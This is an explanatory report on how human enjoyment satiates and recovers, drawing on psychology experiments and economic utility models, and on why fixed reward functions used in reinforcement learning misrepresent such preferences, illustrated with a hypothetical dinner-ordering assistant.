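# Human preferences that satiate, and why a reward function can misrepresent them

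## What is satiation, and what does a reward function assume about preferences?

Satiation is a temporary fall in a person's enjoyment of something after they have recently consumed it or something similar. For example, someone whose favourite dinner is pizza still does not want pizza every night. Songs, restaurants, toys and new acquaintances lose their appeal in the same way, and Redden (2015) argues in *Desire over Time* that nearly everyone satiates on nearly every experience if it is repeated often enough. Enjoyment usually returns after a pause. Economists and psychologists have written about satiation since the nineteenth century. It matters in artificial intelligence because designers often describe what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and then build a system to maximize the total.

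Suppose an assistant program orders a woman's dinner each day. On some scale, her enjoyment of a pizza is 3 when she has not had one lately, compared with 2 for a salad and 1 for a soup. The assistant records pizza as the highest-value meal and orders it every day from Monday on. If every pizza were worth 3, this would be the best plan, because seven pizzas would total 21 and any salad or soup would lower the total. But the assistant is applying to every evening a value that was true only when she had not had pizza lately, and by Wednesday she would rather have the soup.

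### Satiation and its neighbours

Several other effects look like satiation from outside, and they call for different dinners.

Suppose that within a single meal, the first slice adds 1.5 to her enjoyment, the second 1 and the third 0.5. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. They usually trace the idea to Hermann Heinrich Gossen's treatise of 1854. According to his first law, in the English translation cited in van Daal's *The Entwickelung According to Gossen* (2012), the intensity of a pleasure keeps falling if we continue it "without interruption until satiety is ultimately reached". HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen* names Jeremy Bentham and Daniel Bernoulli among his forerunners, and credits the label "Gossen's First Law" to Wilhelm Lexis, who used it in 1895.

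The textbook law differs from Gossen's in how it treats time. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* states it for a stock of goods: the more of a good a person already has, the less they benefit from a given addition. Marshall assumed that no time passes in which the person's tastes could change, so a growing love of good music is not an exception to the law. *Enjoyment Takes Time* (Nisticò, 2014) argues that economists were therefore wrong to read Gossen's law as an early version of Marshall's, because Gossen wrote about how long an enjoyment lasts and how often it is repeated. In Gossen's example, a poor man who eats a roast only on holidays enjoys it more than a man who eats his fill of it every day, and even the daily eater would enjoy it more after a wait.

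Even if the assistant knew the value of each slice, it could order the right number and still send pizza every night, because its count of slices starts again from zero at each dinner.

If a fourth slice would take 0.5 away, then three slices are her bliss point, the amount beyond which more makes her worse off. Together, the three slices give the 3 that the assistant recorded. Wieser, in *Natural Value* (1889), wrote of a "satiation point" at which the desire for food stops for a time and may turn into surfeit and disgust. He distinguished these passing sensations from the want as a whole, which keeps its strength as long as the person stays healthy. Satisfying the want even stimulates it, by awakening a desire for variety. So a bliss point limits only the size of tonight's meal.

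Satiation can carry over from one occasion to the next. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility under Satiation and Habituation*, give the examples of a rich dinner that loses its attraction after a heavy lunch and a trip to Hawaii the year after another trip to Hawaii. They account for the different time scales by letting satiation fade with a half-life that depends on the good. Redden uses the word more broadly, for any drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, which includes enjoying each successive slice of a food less and tiring of a repeated advertisement. The narrower sense, in which satiation builds up over occasions and fades during a pause, is the one that matters for planning dinners. It also makes a word like "chocoholic" a little misleading. Redden would rather treat a strong desire as a current state than as an enduring trait.

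Standard economic models of choice over time assume consumption independence, which means that the value of consuming something now does not depend on what the person consumed before. Tjalling Koopmans, who axiomatized such models in 1960, postulated that the goods a person consumes in the first period have no effect on her preferences among later sequences of goods. Someone who chooses salad today because she ate pizza yesterday violates this postulate.

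Hedonic adaptation is slower than satiation and concerns lasting circumstances. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, use the term for processes that weaken the long-term emotional impact of good and bad conditions. They give the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. When he arrives he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Later his neutral point may shift, so that the small cell feels ordinary and the larger one becomes worth striving for. Or he may become desensitised, in which case both his misery and his interest in the larger cell fade. Similarly, a woman who moves to a street with a fine pizzeria may delight in it for a month but barely notice it after six months, and eating salad for one night does not restore her delight. Frederick and Loewenstein also describe the opposite process, sensitisation, in which a constant stimulus has a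 stronger effect over time, as when a roommate grows more irritating each week.

Habit formation resembles the prisoner's shifting neutral point, but here the amount a person is used to consuming shifts, and with it the amount she needs for the same enjoyment. People who get used to expensive restaurants judge every dinner against them. Satiation and habit formation are easy to confuse because both reduce how much a person enjoys repeating yesterday's dinner, but satiation lowers the value of an extra helping while habit formation raises it. A satiated person therefore gains from a break or a change of dish, while a habituated person wants more of the same. Baucells and Sarin treat satiation as a short-run effect and habituation as a long-run one, and expect one good to produce both in differing degrees. The two effects can offset each other. For example, Baucells and Sarin suggest that someone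 used to classical music may listen all day without tiring of it, while a newcomer soon has enough.

Finally, tastes can change permanently. She may give up cheese on principle, or learn to like bitter greens. Gossen thought that the purest pleasures become real pleasures only after a person has educated himself for them, and Marshall wrote of the music lover that he is "not the same at the beginning as at the end". A week of dinner orders would not distinguish such a change from satiation, but a month without pizza would. By then the satiation would be gone and pizza would be back at 3, whereas a lost taste for cheese would still be lost.

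### States, actions and rewards

To describe the assistant's mistake exactly, we need some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with systems learning to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that finds its environment in some state and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state. Here the action is the dinner the assistant orders, and the state is whatever description of the situation the program uses, perhaps the weekday and the list of open restaurants. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards that results.

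The reward function R gives a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of these numbers, and usually a discounted sum:

R(s₀, a₀) + δR(s₁, a₁) + δ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor δ (Murphy writes it γ) lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. With δ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts as 0.86. With δ = 0, only the present step's reward counts. But discounting does not produce variety. If pizza earns 3 in every state, and ordering it changes no later reward, pizza is the best order every day whatever δ is.

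A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present state and action, not on the history that led to them. The term comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model in the field, where the next state likewise depends only on the present state and action. Satiation is an effect of history, but a Markov reward can still represent it if the designer includes the relevant history in the state. For example, if the state includes "pizza yesterday", the reward can give pizza a low number today. Murphy remarks in a footnote that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state until it holds the entire past. The footnote is about how states follow one another, but the same method works for rewards.

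This technique, called state augmentation, adds a summary of the past to the state. The summary could be a complete history, but that grows with every meal, and Murphy notes that such records take a lot of time and space to work with. Economists have equations for a much smaller summary called the satiation level, which is a single number that adds up past consumption and gives less weight to older consumption.

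*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that adding up rewards for separate states and actions cannot easily express preferences that stretch over time, such as the desire to keep a promise or the value of a coherent life story, without careful feature engineering, which means deliberately choosing what the state records. This seems a fair description of common practice. But satiation is among the easier cases, because a list of recent dinners is easy to store. It is harder to say what a program would have to record to determine whether a life story is coherent.

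### Where the numbers come from

Few people could write down R for their own dinners, so designers estimate it from behaviour, which is called reward learning. It has two main forms. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program examines what the woman has ordered for herself and looks for a reward function under which those orders would be good choices. In learning from comparisons, the program presents two options, asks which she prefers, and fits a reward function that scores the preferred option higher. The options may also be short segments of a trajectory, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes preferences over pairs of such segments as the basis of a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

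To turn her answers into numbers, the designer needs a model of how people compare segments. In one model, she favours the segment with the larger total reward. The 2022 paper proposes that she instead compares segments by regret, which is roughly how far each one falls short of the best available course of action. It reports that the choice of model affects how well the learned reward function matches her interests. Both models use rewards for states and actions, so if the state doesn't record what she had for dinner last night, the learned rewards can't depend on it.

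According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), existing techniques for aligning AI with human preferences model them with a single, static reward function, even though preferences change. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences are not stable over time and context, which is a problem for a procedure that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. If someone chooses pizza over salad on a Monday, the procedure may still use that answer a year later.

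Her reward function could have changed by Tuesday, which is how the 2024 paper on changing reward functions treats changing preferences in general. Or the function could be the same and her state different, because she has just eaten pizza. The second description is more natural for satiation. She could have predicted on Monday that she would not want pizza again on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not think Monday's order was a mistake. Someone who has given up cheese on principle may well think their earlier orders were a mistake, which raises the question of which of their preferences a system should serve. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, whom Nisticò quotes, went further and treated all tastes as fixed and the same for everyone, comparing them to the Rocky Mountains. We can count yesterday's pizza as part of her state without accepting that broader claim.

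It also helps to specify what the number measures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that the word "reward" has come to cover preferences, goals, intents, desires and values without distinction. Similarly, "She likes pizza best" could mean that she enjoys pizza most when she hasn't had it recently, that she would pick it tonight, or that she wants it more often than any other dish. In the dinner example, the number measures how much she enjoys the meal as she eats it.

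### What the state leaves out

The context of a meal is everything, apart from the dish itself, that affects how much a person enjoys it. A reward function gives pizza one number in each state, so it will be wrong if her enjoyment of pizza varies with context that the state leaves out. Suppose she enjoys pizza more on Monday, when it is worth 3 to her, than on Tuesday, when it is worth less than a salad. If a program's state is "dinner time, at home" on both evenings, its number for pizza will be wrong on at least one of them, and if it learns the average, it will be wrong on both. A reward function whose state included the missing context would avoid this error, though stating the exact conditions requires theorems. It remains to ask how much of the past the state must include, and whether a program can learn it from her choices.

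The obvious parts of the context are how much pizza she has had recently and how long ago she had it. Similar items count too, so a calzone at lunch makes pizza at dinner less appealing. But small differences can matter. Wieser pointed out that each new volume makes a book collector want more, while a duplicate doesn't interest him. Attention also matters, because people seem to satiate most on whatever aspect of an experience they are attending to, which in food is often the flavour, as Redden reports. Company may matter too, if sharing the same pizza with friends makes it a different experience. Food is also worth more to a hungry person, but Redden judges satiation to be largely nonphysiological. People who are too full for another bite of the main course will still look forward to dessert.

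An assistant that places the orders has the amounts and dates in its log. The log won't include the calzone, the friends or her appetite unless she reports them or the assistant can infer them.

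## How does enjoyment fall and recover, and what changes its course?

Psychologists usually study satiation by asking people to repeat a pleasant experience many times and rate it each time. They often call the resulting fall in enjoyment hedonic decline. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) describes a 1999 study in which Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman played people 45 seconds of a favourite song fifteen times in quick succession. The listeners liked it at first, but after six plays they were clearly enjoying it less.

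Fewer studies have followed people through the recovery, and their results differ. Redden reports that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks did not tire of it, so a week was apparently long enough for them to recover. But Galak and colleagues report that Dutch participants who ate pasta with a curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks tired of it considerably. Recovery from music can take even longer. People who had heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times had recovered little three weeks later.

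No single rate of recovery fits these results. If half of a person's satiation carried over from each day to the next, less than 1% would remain after a week and practically none after three weeks. That rate would fit the macaroni but not the curry or the song. So the dinner assistant could not estimate how quickly the woman recovers from one dish and apply that rate to everything she eats.

### Bodily, perceptual and reflective causes

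Redden attributes satiation to feedback from the body, changes in perception, and reflection on past consumption. He gives the example of a thirsty woman who drinks lemonade on a hot day. The bodily cause is that her first sip is a relief, but later sips meet less of a need. Her sense of taste also adjusts to the sweetness (adaptation), and her attention drifts to the sounds and people in the room (habituation). Redden counts both as changes in perception. If she thinks about how often she has been drinking lemonade lately, that reflection adds to her satiation.

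The causes of satiation act at different speeds. Redden estimates that bodily feedback from food takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, whereas perception changes almost at once and reflection can have an effect whenever a person remembers past consumption. In a long restaurant meal, changes in perception would account for the first drop in enjoyment, and digestion for more of the later decline. A week later, the diner may still find the same dish unappealing, mainly because she remembers eating it.

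Michel Cabanac used a smell to demonstrate the bodily cause of falling enjoyment. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes how he had fasting participants rate the scent of orange syrup repeatedly over an hour. They kept finding it pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings fell steeply within the hour. They smelled the syrup repeatedly in both cases, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference.

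Fullness may also work partly through memory. Stevenson, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety*, asked people to recall memories of food before and after lunch. After lunch the memories were less positive or more negative, and this shift correlated with the change in people's desire for food. If fullness does work partly through memory, the bodily and reflective causes overlap, and a model that adds them up separately would count part of the effect twice.

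Bodily feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Redden points out that liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion, and that the size of the fall is not closely linked to the calories eaten. Liking also falls mostly for the food just eaten, which researchers call sensory-specific satiety. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Rolls and colleagues in 1981, participants taste and rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, and then taste and rate them all again. Their liking drops much more for the food they ate than for the others, though foods with a similar flavour, texture, shape or smell also lose some of their appeal. The effect peaks a couple of minutes after eating and has hardly faded an hour later.

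*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* recounts how Edmund Rolls discovered the effect while recording from a neuron in a macaque's hypothalamus. The neuron stopped responding to a sweet taste once the monkey had eaten its fill, but responded strongly again when the monkey saw a peanut that Rolls had pulled from his pocket. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which sends signals to this part of the hypothalamus, also respond less to a food that the animal has eaten to satiety while responding to other foods as before.

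Because of sensory-specific satiety, people eat more when a meal is varied. *Sensory specific satiety* cites a study in which participants ate 60% more in a four-course meal than in a single-course one, and Redden reports an increase of over 40% when four courses consist of different foods. Amnesic patients, who don't remember having recently eaten, also show sensory-specific satiety, so this part of satiation does not seem to require conscious reflection. Other parts do seem to depend on memory. Redden reports that people who watched television during lunch ate more at a later meal, presumably because they remembered less of the lunch.

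It is harder to say which foods count as similar. In one experiment that Redden reviews, people satiated more when two foods shared a blueberry flavour than when they shared a creamy texture. In another, with bread, shared hardness mattered more than shared flavour. People who ate M&M's of one colour tired of that colour more than of the others, although all the colours taste the same. A calzone is presumably similar to pizza on almost every measure, but an assistant would have to learn from the woman's reactions whether garlic bread is similar enough to reduce her enjoyment of pizza.

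### How the same intake can satiate people differently

Several experiments have tested whether satiation depends only on what people consume and when. They kept consumption the same across groups and changed something else. If only consumption and its timing mattered, the groups would lose enjoyment at the same rate.

Redden (2008), in *Reducing Satiation*, tested how labels affect enjoyment. In one of three studies, people ate 22 jelly beans in five fruit flavours and rated their enjoyment as they went. Some saw a specific label for each bean, such as "cherry" or "tangerine", while others saw only "jelly bean". According to the press summary, *Trying to stay on a strict diet?* (2008), both groups gave similar ratings early on, but those who saw specific labels kept enjoying the beans for longer. Redden attributes this to specific categories drawing attention to the differences between the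 beans, which makes eating them feel less repetitive. He found a similar effect when people looked at nature photographs under headings like "bird" and "beach" rather than one general heading.

Finer categories may not always help. *When promoting similarity slows satiation* (2018) reports five studies, covering music, art and food, in which finding similarities among the items could slow satiation. The proposed reason is that people then group everything into a single category and notice how varied it is. On both accounts, satiation depends on how much variety people notice, which a label can increase or reduce.

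Memory can have the same effect long after the consumption is over. *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009) reports the experiment in which people heard a favourite song twenty times and had regained little of their enjoyment three weeks later, although they had heard other music in the meantime. By Redden's account, participants who were asked to recall the other artists could enjoy the song as much as ever. The paper's title refers to the finding that people do not usually recall this variety unless someone prompts them. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* describes similar results for friends and food. People were keener to spend time with a close friend after thinking about socializing with other friends, and a preferred jelly bean tasted better to people who recalled eating other flavours.

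People's beliefs about how much they have consumed also affect how much they satiate. *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline* (Kim, 2023) describes an earlier study in which everyone looked at a pleasing photograph twenty times. The experimenters led some people to think that twenty was a lot and others that it was a little, and the first group tired of the photograph more. Redden reports that people also satiated more when a computer clock ran fast, so that less time seemed to have passed since they last consumed something, and when experimenters asked them to count their swallows while eating.

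Kim's own work is about how consumption is divided up. For example, six photographs could be split over three social media posts as three, two and one, or as one, two and three, with the photographs in the same order. Across five experiments and one archival study, Kim finds that enjoyment declines less when successive units, such as posts, get smaller than when they get larger. He argues that people compare each unit with the one before, so a shrinking unit seems like less consumption. The difference is smaller when people have an outside standard for how much is normal, which supports this explanation.

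People can even become satiated without consuming anything. In *Thought for food*, Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau (2010) asked participants to imagine eating a food one piece at a time and then offered them the actual food. In five experiments, people who imagined eating it many times ate less of it than people who imagined eating it fewer times, imagined eating a different food, or did not imagine eating. Scientific American reports that those who imagined eating 30 M&M's later ate half as many as those who imagined putting 30 quarters into a laundry machine.

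Imagined eating appears to reduce how much people want a food rather than how much they like it, which is how Morewedge and colleagues explain the lower intake. *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake only when self-regulatory resources are available* (Missbach, Florack and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern with gummy bears. Its 95 participants ate an average of 24.6 grams after imagining gummy bears and 32.9 grams after imagining coins, but their ratings of how much they liked gummy bears hardly changed. Imagining 36 bears had no detectably greater effect than imagining 18, which does not fit well with the idea that each imagined piece adds to the effect. In a second study, with walnuts, imagined eating did not reduce intake among people who had first done a task meant to use up their self-control.

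The evidence from replications is mixed. Camerer and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2018 as part of a large replication project and found the effect again (p = 0.0006). They had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original, according to FORRT's *Thought for Food*, an entry in an online record of replications. At least one other attempt found no significant effect. In 2026, Parsons and colleagues failed to replicate a related claim, that people who simulate eating more choose smaller portions. Participants with higher simulation scores did not select fewer French fries, according to FORRT's *Changing the influence of portion size on consumer behavior via imagined consumption*. Vivid, repeated imagining seems to lower intake in some conditions, but thinking about a food doesn't necessarily make people want less of it. Missbach and colleagues note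 that ordinary thoughts about food often increase appetite.

Sharing an experience also changes how quickly people tire of it. Earlier research suggested that people react more intensely to shared experiences, but it looked at single occasions. In five studies of repeated experiences, Bhargave, Montgomery and Redden (2018, *Collective satiation*) found that people satiated faster when they felt they were sharing the experience with others. They propose that people who share an experience also think about the others repeating it, which makes the repetition more noticeable. Together, these findings imply that company could make someone enjoy the first pizza more but the fourth less.

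An activity's purpose can also affect how quickly people tire of it. *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) reviews an experiment in which O'Brien and Samantha Kassirer gave people $5 to spend in the same way every day for five days. Some bought themselves a small treat, such as a coffee, and others gave the money away, for example in a café's tip jar. The givers' happiness declined more slowly. In a second experiment, people took longer to tire of a game when their winnings went to a charity than when they kept the money. The second experiment is more convincing because everyone played the same game, whereas the first compared two different activities. O'Brien calls the decline hedonic adaptation, but this report treats it as satiation because the pleasures are brief and repeated.

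O'Brien also describes an experiment in which people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands, but only in the first of two rounds. By the second round, the chopsticks were no longer new. So a change of context may refresh an old pleasure, but people can get used to the new context too.

In some of these experiments, researchers asked people how much they were enjoying something, while in others they weighed what people ate or counted how often they chose something. Redden accepts such behaviour as evidence about satiation but warns that other factors could explain it. The experiments with the jelly beans, the song and the game are therefore better evidence about enjoyment than those with the M&M's or the gummy bears.

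### Pauses can reverse the preference for variety

The timing of consumption affects how fast enjoyment falls and what people should consume next. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein tested this with 106 members of an online panel, who each picked three favourites from a list of 21 songs. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard nine plays of a random mix of their three favourites. In each group, some people heard the plays one directly after another, and others had a one-minute gap between plays.

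Without gaps, the people who heard the mix enjoyed the session more than those who heard only their top choice. With gaps, those who heard only their top choice enjoyed it more. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The ratings after each play suggest why. When people heard their top choice repeatedly without gaps, their enjoyment fell by an average of 3 per play. With gaps, it fell by 0.58, which was not significantly different from zero. (These are presumably points on the 101-point rating scale. The paper calls the slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor cannot go below −1.) Most of the satiation faded within a minute, so there was little reason to settle for the second-best song. Similarly, if the assistant ordered dinner once a month instead of every night, it might well be right to order pizza each time.

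In another of their experiments, 138 students viewed a series of 16 beach photographs, chosen from a set of 12 with repeats allowed, with gaps of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. Among the students who picked each photograph just before seeing it, those with longer gaps chose fewer different ones. Students who chose the whole series in advance showed no such trend. The first result is what we would expect if satiation fades during the gaps, but the evidence is weaker than for the songs. The paper reports the trend as significant at the 5% level, but an ordinary two-sided test on its F-value of 2.92 would give a p-value of about 0.09.

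However, people in the song experiment whose sessions had gaps enjoyed them less overall than people whose sessions had none. In the photograph experiment, average enjoyment fell from 1.67 without gaps to −0.19 with 90-second gaps, on a scale from −4 to 4, and the fall was steeper among those who had chosen in advance. The waiting may have been tedious, since it involved unrelated tasks or a loading bar. A pause can restore a song's appeal while making the whole session less pleasant, and a model fitted only to ratings of the whole session would not separate these two effects.

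### How people differ

Studies usually report the average decline across a group, which can hide differences between people. If half of a group never tired of a song and the other half tired of it within two plays, the average rating would settle at a middling level that matched neither half.

*Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) instead examines how each person's enjoyment changes over time, and finds three profiles. Enjoyment declines little or not at all in some people, steadily in others, and rapidly from the start in the rest. A person's profile is relatively stable, so researchers can use her decline on one stimulus to predict her decline on a new one, or on the same one later. The profiles also affect whether and how soon people choose to consume something again. Need for Cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking,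 partly explains who has which profile.

This stability would help the dinner assistant, which could use the woman's response to repeated pizza to help predict her response to repeated sushi. If she turned out to have a flat profile, pizza every night would be a much smaller mistake. However, the stability is only relative, and it concerns the shape of the decline. The results for macaroni, curry pasta and songs suggest that recovery may still vary a great deal between items.

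Other traits affect satiation in some settings. Redden describes research in which people with more self-control satiated faster on a candy bar than on raisins, apparently because they paid closer attention to how much they ate when the food was unhealthy. People aged 45 to 60 did not show the usual sensory-specific satiety. They still tired of eating, but they tired of the food they had eaten no more than of other foods. *Savoring Satiety*, published in 2025, calls the evidence that sensory-specific satiety is impaired in obesity inconclusive, since most studies have found it neither reduced nor increased. Some studies that Redden cites did find a difference in salivation. Obese women and children salivated almost as much when they saw the same food repeatedly, whereas their nonobese counterparts salivated less.

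### When repetition raises liking

Repetition sometimes makes people like something more, most likely when it is unfamiliar. Robert Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect in 1968. In research cited by Galak and colleagues, Kahneman and Snell found that repetition made people like a favourite song less, but people who initially disliked a yogurt came to like it more as they kept eating it. Redden adds that they ate it daily for a week and had expected to like it less.

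A new dish could therefore become more appealing over the first few meals and then less appealing. An assistant that had seen someone eat it only twice might conclude that they never tire of it. Galak and colleagues speculate that pauses would slow the rise in enjoyment as well as the decline.

Habit can also outweigh satiation. Someone who has coffee every morning is unlikely to ask for tea for variety, as Galak and colleagues point out, even if she has tired of coffee a little. Her steady orders would look like evidence that she does not satiate at all.

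### What a model would need as inputs

The simplest models of satiation track only the satiation level. Redden calls these models "metered" and argues that people partly construct their satiation in the moment. The experiments show more precisely where metered models fail.

The model can accommodate the jelly bean result fairly easily. The labels were present while people ate, so it could let a bean add less to the satiation level when its label distinguishes it from the previous one. The same approach could handle distraction, counting and company, as long as the model has some record of them. Each meal would then add more or less to the satiation level depending on the circumstances.

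The song result is harder to model. The listeners who recalled other artists had heard the favourite song as often and as recently as those who did not, so any formula that uses only past consumption would predict the same enjoyment for both groups, however it weighted the past. The groups differed in what they thought about immediately before the test, so a model would also need information about the present moment to predict the difference.

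The assistant already has amounts and dates in its log, and it could obtain some of the other inputs fairly easily. It can compare menus to estimate how similar two dishes are. It could use the number of portions to guess whether the woman has company, and the time since her last known meal to guess whether she is hungry. It could learn how quickly her enjoyment usually declines over a few weeks of orders, provided that it sometimes repeats a dish and sometimes leaves a gap. It should also record whether a dish is new to her. But it would rarely know whether she watched television at lunch or has been thinking about pizza all day.

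Her enjoyment also has to be measured more than once. A single early rating of the jelly beans would have missed the effect of the labels. Redden mentions a similar result for chocolates available only for a limited time. The scarcity didn't change how much people enjoyed the chocolates at first, but it slowed their satiation.

Finally, the inputs should include the assistant's own messages. If it lists "margherita" on Monday and "quattro formaggi" on Thursday, she may tire of them more slowly than if it lists "pizza" twice. Reminding her that she had salad and soup in between might make Thursday's pizza even more enjoyable. If the assistant recorded only the dishes, it would mistake the effects of its own wording for changes in how much she likes pizza.

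## How do economists write satiation into a utility function?

Most economic models of choice over time are versions of discounted utility, which Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. Suppose a person consumes an amount x₁ in the first period, x₂ in the second, and so on. The model gives her whole plan the value

v(x₁) + δv(x₂) + δ²v(x₃) + …

where v(x) is the utility of consuming x within one period and δ is the discount factor. This sum has the same form as the discounted reward in reinforcement learning, and it makes the same mistake about daily pizza.

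The mistake comes from assuming consumption independence. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives the example of choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Under this assumption, the choice should not depend on whether the person ate Italian food last night or expects to eat it tomorrow. The model's founders did not believe this. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum of utilities, and later wrote that the wine someone drank yesterday could be expected to affect their choice between wine and milk today. Koopmans conceded that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism" for the independence assumption. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model became dominant largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest.

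Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. One of them, "the absence of intertemporal complementarity", is the same as consumption independence. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected some technical errors in his work and reduced its intuitive content to two axioms, both of which are violated by someone who satiates.

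Under the first axiom, stationarity, a person's ranking of plans that begin with the same meal should stay the same if we remove that meal and move everything else a day earlier. Suppose the woman with the dinner assistant has had no pizza lately. She prefers pizza followed by a week of soup to salad followed by a week of soup. But if both plans start with an extra pizza dinner, she prefers the one that continues with salad.

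Satiation can violate the second axiom, initial-tradeoff independence, which requires that a person's trade-offs between today and tomorrow not depend on what she will consume later. If she is going to have pizza on Wednesday, she would rather have pizza on Monday and salad on Tuesday than the reverse, because this leaves a gap between the pizzas. If she is going to have salad on Wednesday, she would rather have salad on Monday and pizza on Tuesday.

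Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that discounted utility describes a person's preferences exactly when they satisfy these two axioms and some technical conditions. So no choice of v and δ can describe the woman's preferences. Changing how the model discounts the future doesn't help. Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, points out that quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present, also rules out variety-seeking, because it still assumes consumption independence.

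Discounted utility can include diminishing marginal utility if v is concave, meaning its curve flattens as x rises. For the woman's slices of pizza, v(1) = 1.5, v(2) = 2.5 and v(3) = 3. But the model starts again from v(0) every evening, so a concave v gives her a reason to spread six slices over two evenings, but not to have a salad in between.

### Adding a satiation level

Baucells and Sarin keep the concave curve but change where on it each meal begins. In their model, which they introduced in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007), a person starts period t with a satiation level yₜ left over from past consumption. Consuming xₜ then gives her

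v(yₜ + xₜ) − v(yₜ).

The first term is the height of the curve after the meal, and the second is its height before. The meal is worth the difference between them. Because the curve flattens, the same meal is worth less to her if she starts out more satiated. If she eats nothing, the difference is zero however satiated she is, so being satiated is not unpleasant in itself.

The value of a whole plan is the sum of δ^(t−1)[v(yₜ + xₜ) − v(yₜ)] over all periods, and the satiation level changes between periods according to

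yₜ₊₁ = ρ(yₜ + xₜ).

The retention factor ρ, which Baucells and Sarin write γ, lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and one period per day, a pizza adds 0.5 to the next day's level, 0.25 to the level the day after that, and so on. If she eats one pizza every day, the level rises towards 1, because at 1 a new pizza brings it to 2 and half of this fades by the next evening.

When ρ = 0, no satiation carries over and the model reduces to discounted utility. When ρ = 1, satiation never fades, so each meal starts at the level where the last one ended. Without discounting, the values of v at the intermediate levels then cancel out of the sum. If she starts with no satiation, her total utility is v of everything she eats in her life, the same as if she had eaten it all in one meal. This is close to Marshall's law for a stock of goods, in which no time passes.

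The value of ρ depends on how long a period lasts. A daily ρ of 0.5 becomes about 0.71 for half a day and almost zero for a week. If satiation with a dish fades at this rate, an economist could ignore it when modeling one dinner a week, but not when modeling one dinner a day.

Baucells and Sarin chose this formula partly because it satisfies a condition they call local substitution, which says that eating two slices of cake a few seconds apart should be worth about the same as eating both at once. Discounted utility fails this test. If each period lasts a few seconds, the woman's first two slices of pizza are worth 1.5 each, or 3 in total, whereas two slices in the same period are worth 2.5. A modeller could therefore raise the total utility of her dinner by dividing it into shorter periods. In the satiation model, ρ is close to 1 over a few seconds, so her satiation level is still about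 1 when she eats the second slice. That slice adds about v(2) − v(1) = 1, so the total is about 2.5 either way.

### Three ways to order dinner

The assistant orders one meal a day, so for each dish x is 1 on the days she eats it and 0 on the others. The model becomes especially simple if we choose the curve

v(z) = az − (λ/2)z².

Eating one unit at satiation level y then gives

v(y + 1) − v(y) = a − (λ/2)(2y + 1) = b − λy, where b = a − λ/2.

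Here b is her enjoyment of the dish when she has not had it lately, and λ is how much each unit of satiation reduces that enjoyment. Some algorithms that learn satiation from behaviour use this linear form.

Suppose that pizza, salad and soup each have their own satiation level, with λ = 4 and ρ = 0.5 for all three. Fresh enjoyment is 3 for pizza, 2 for salad and 1 for soup, as before. If the assistant orders pizza every day, her pizza satiation is 0 on Monday, 0.5 on Tuesday and 0.75 on Wednesday, so her enjoyment is 3, then 1, then 0. It keeps falling towards 3 − 4 = −1, so in the long run she would be better off skipping dinner. The seven pizzas that the assistant valued at 21 give her about 0.9 in total enjoyment.

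If she eats a dish every n days, its satiation level just before each serving settles at ρⁿ/(1 − ρⁿ). That is 1 for a dish she eats daily, 1/3 for every second day and 1/7 for every third day. The table gives her long-run enjoyment of each meal under three plans.

| Plan | Pizza | Salad | Soup | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza every day | −1 | | | −1 |
| Pizza and salad in turn | 1.67 | 0.67 | | 1.17 |
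| Pizza, salad and soup in turn | 2.43 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 1.43 |

Adding soup raises the average even though she enjoys soup less than pizza or salad. The longer gaps between pizzas and between salads make each pizza and each salad worth about 0.76 more.

A four-day cycle of pizza, salad, pizza, soup does better than strict rotation, averaging 1.45, because she eats her favorite dish more often. The best frequency for a dish depends on how much she likes it and how quickly her appetite for it recovers.

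The pattern arises because each pizza lowers her enjoyment of another pizza the next day by 2, of one the day after by 1, and so on, halving each day. If she eats pizza every day, these losses add up to 4, more than the 3 she could get at most from eating one. If she eats it every second day, they add up to 1.33.

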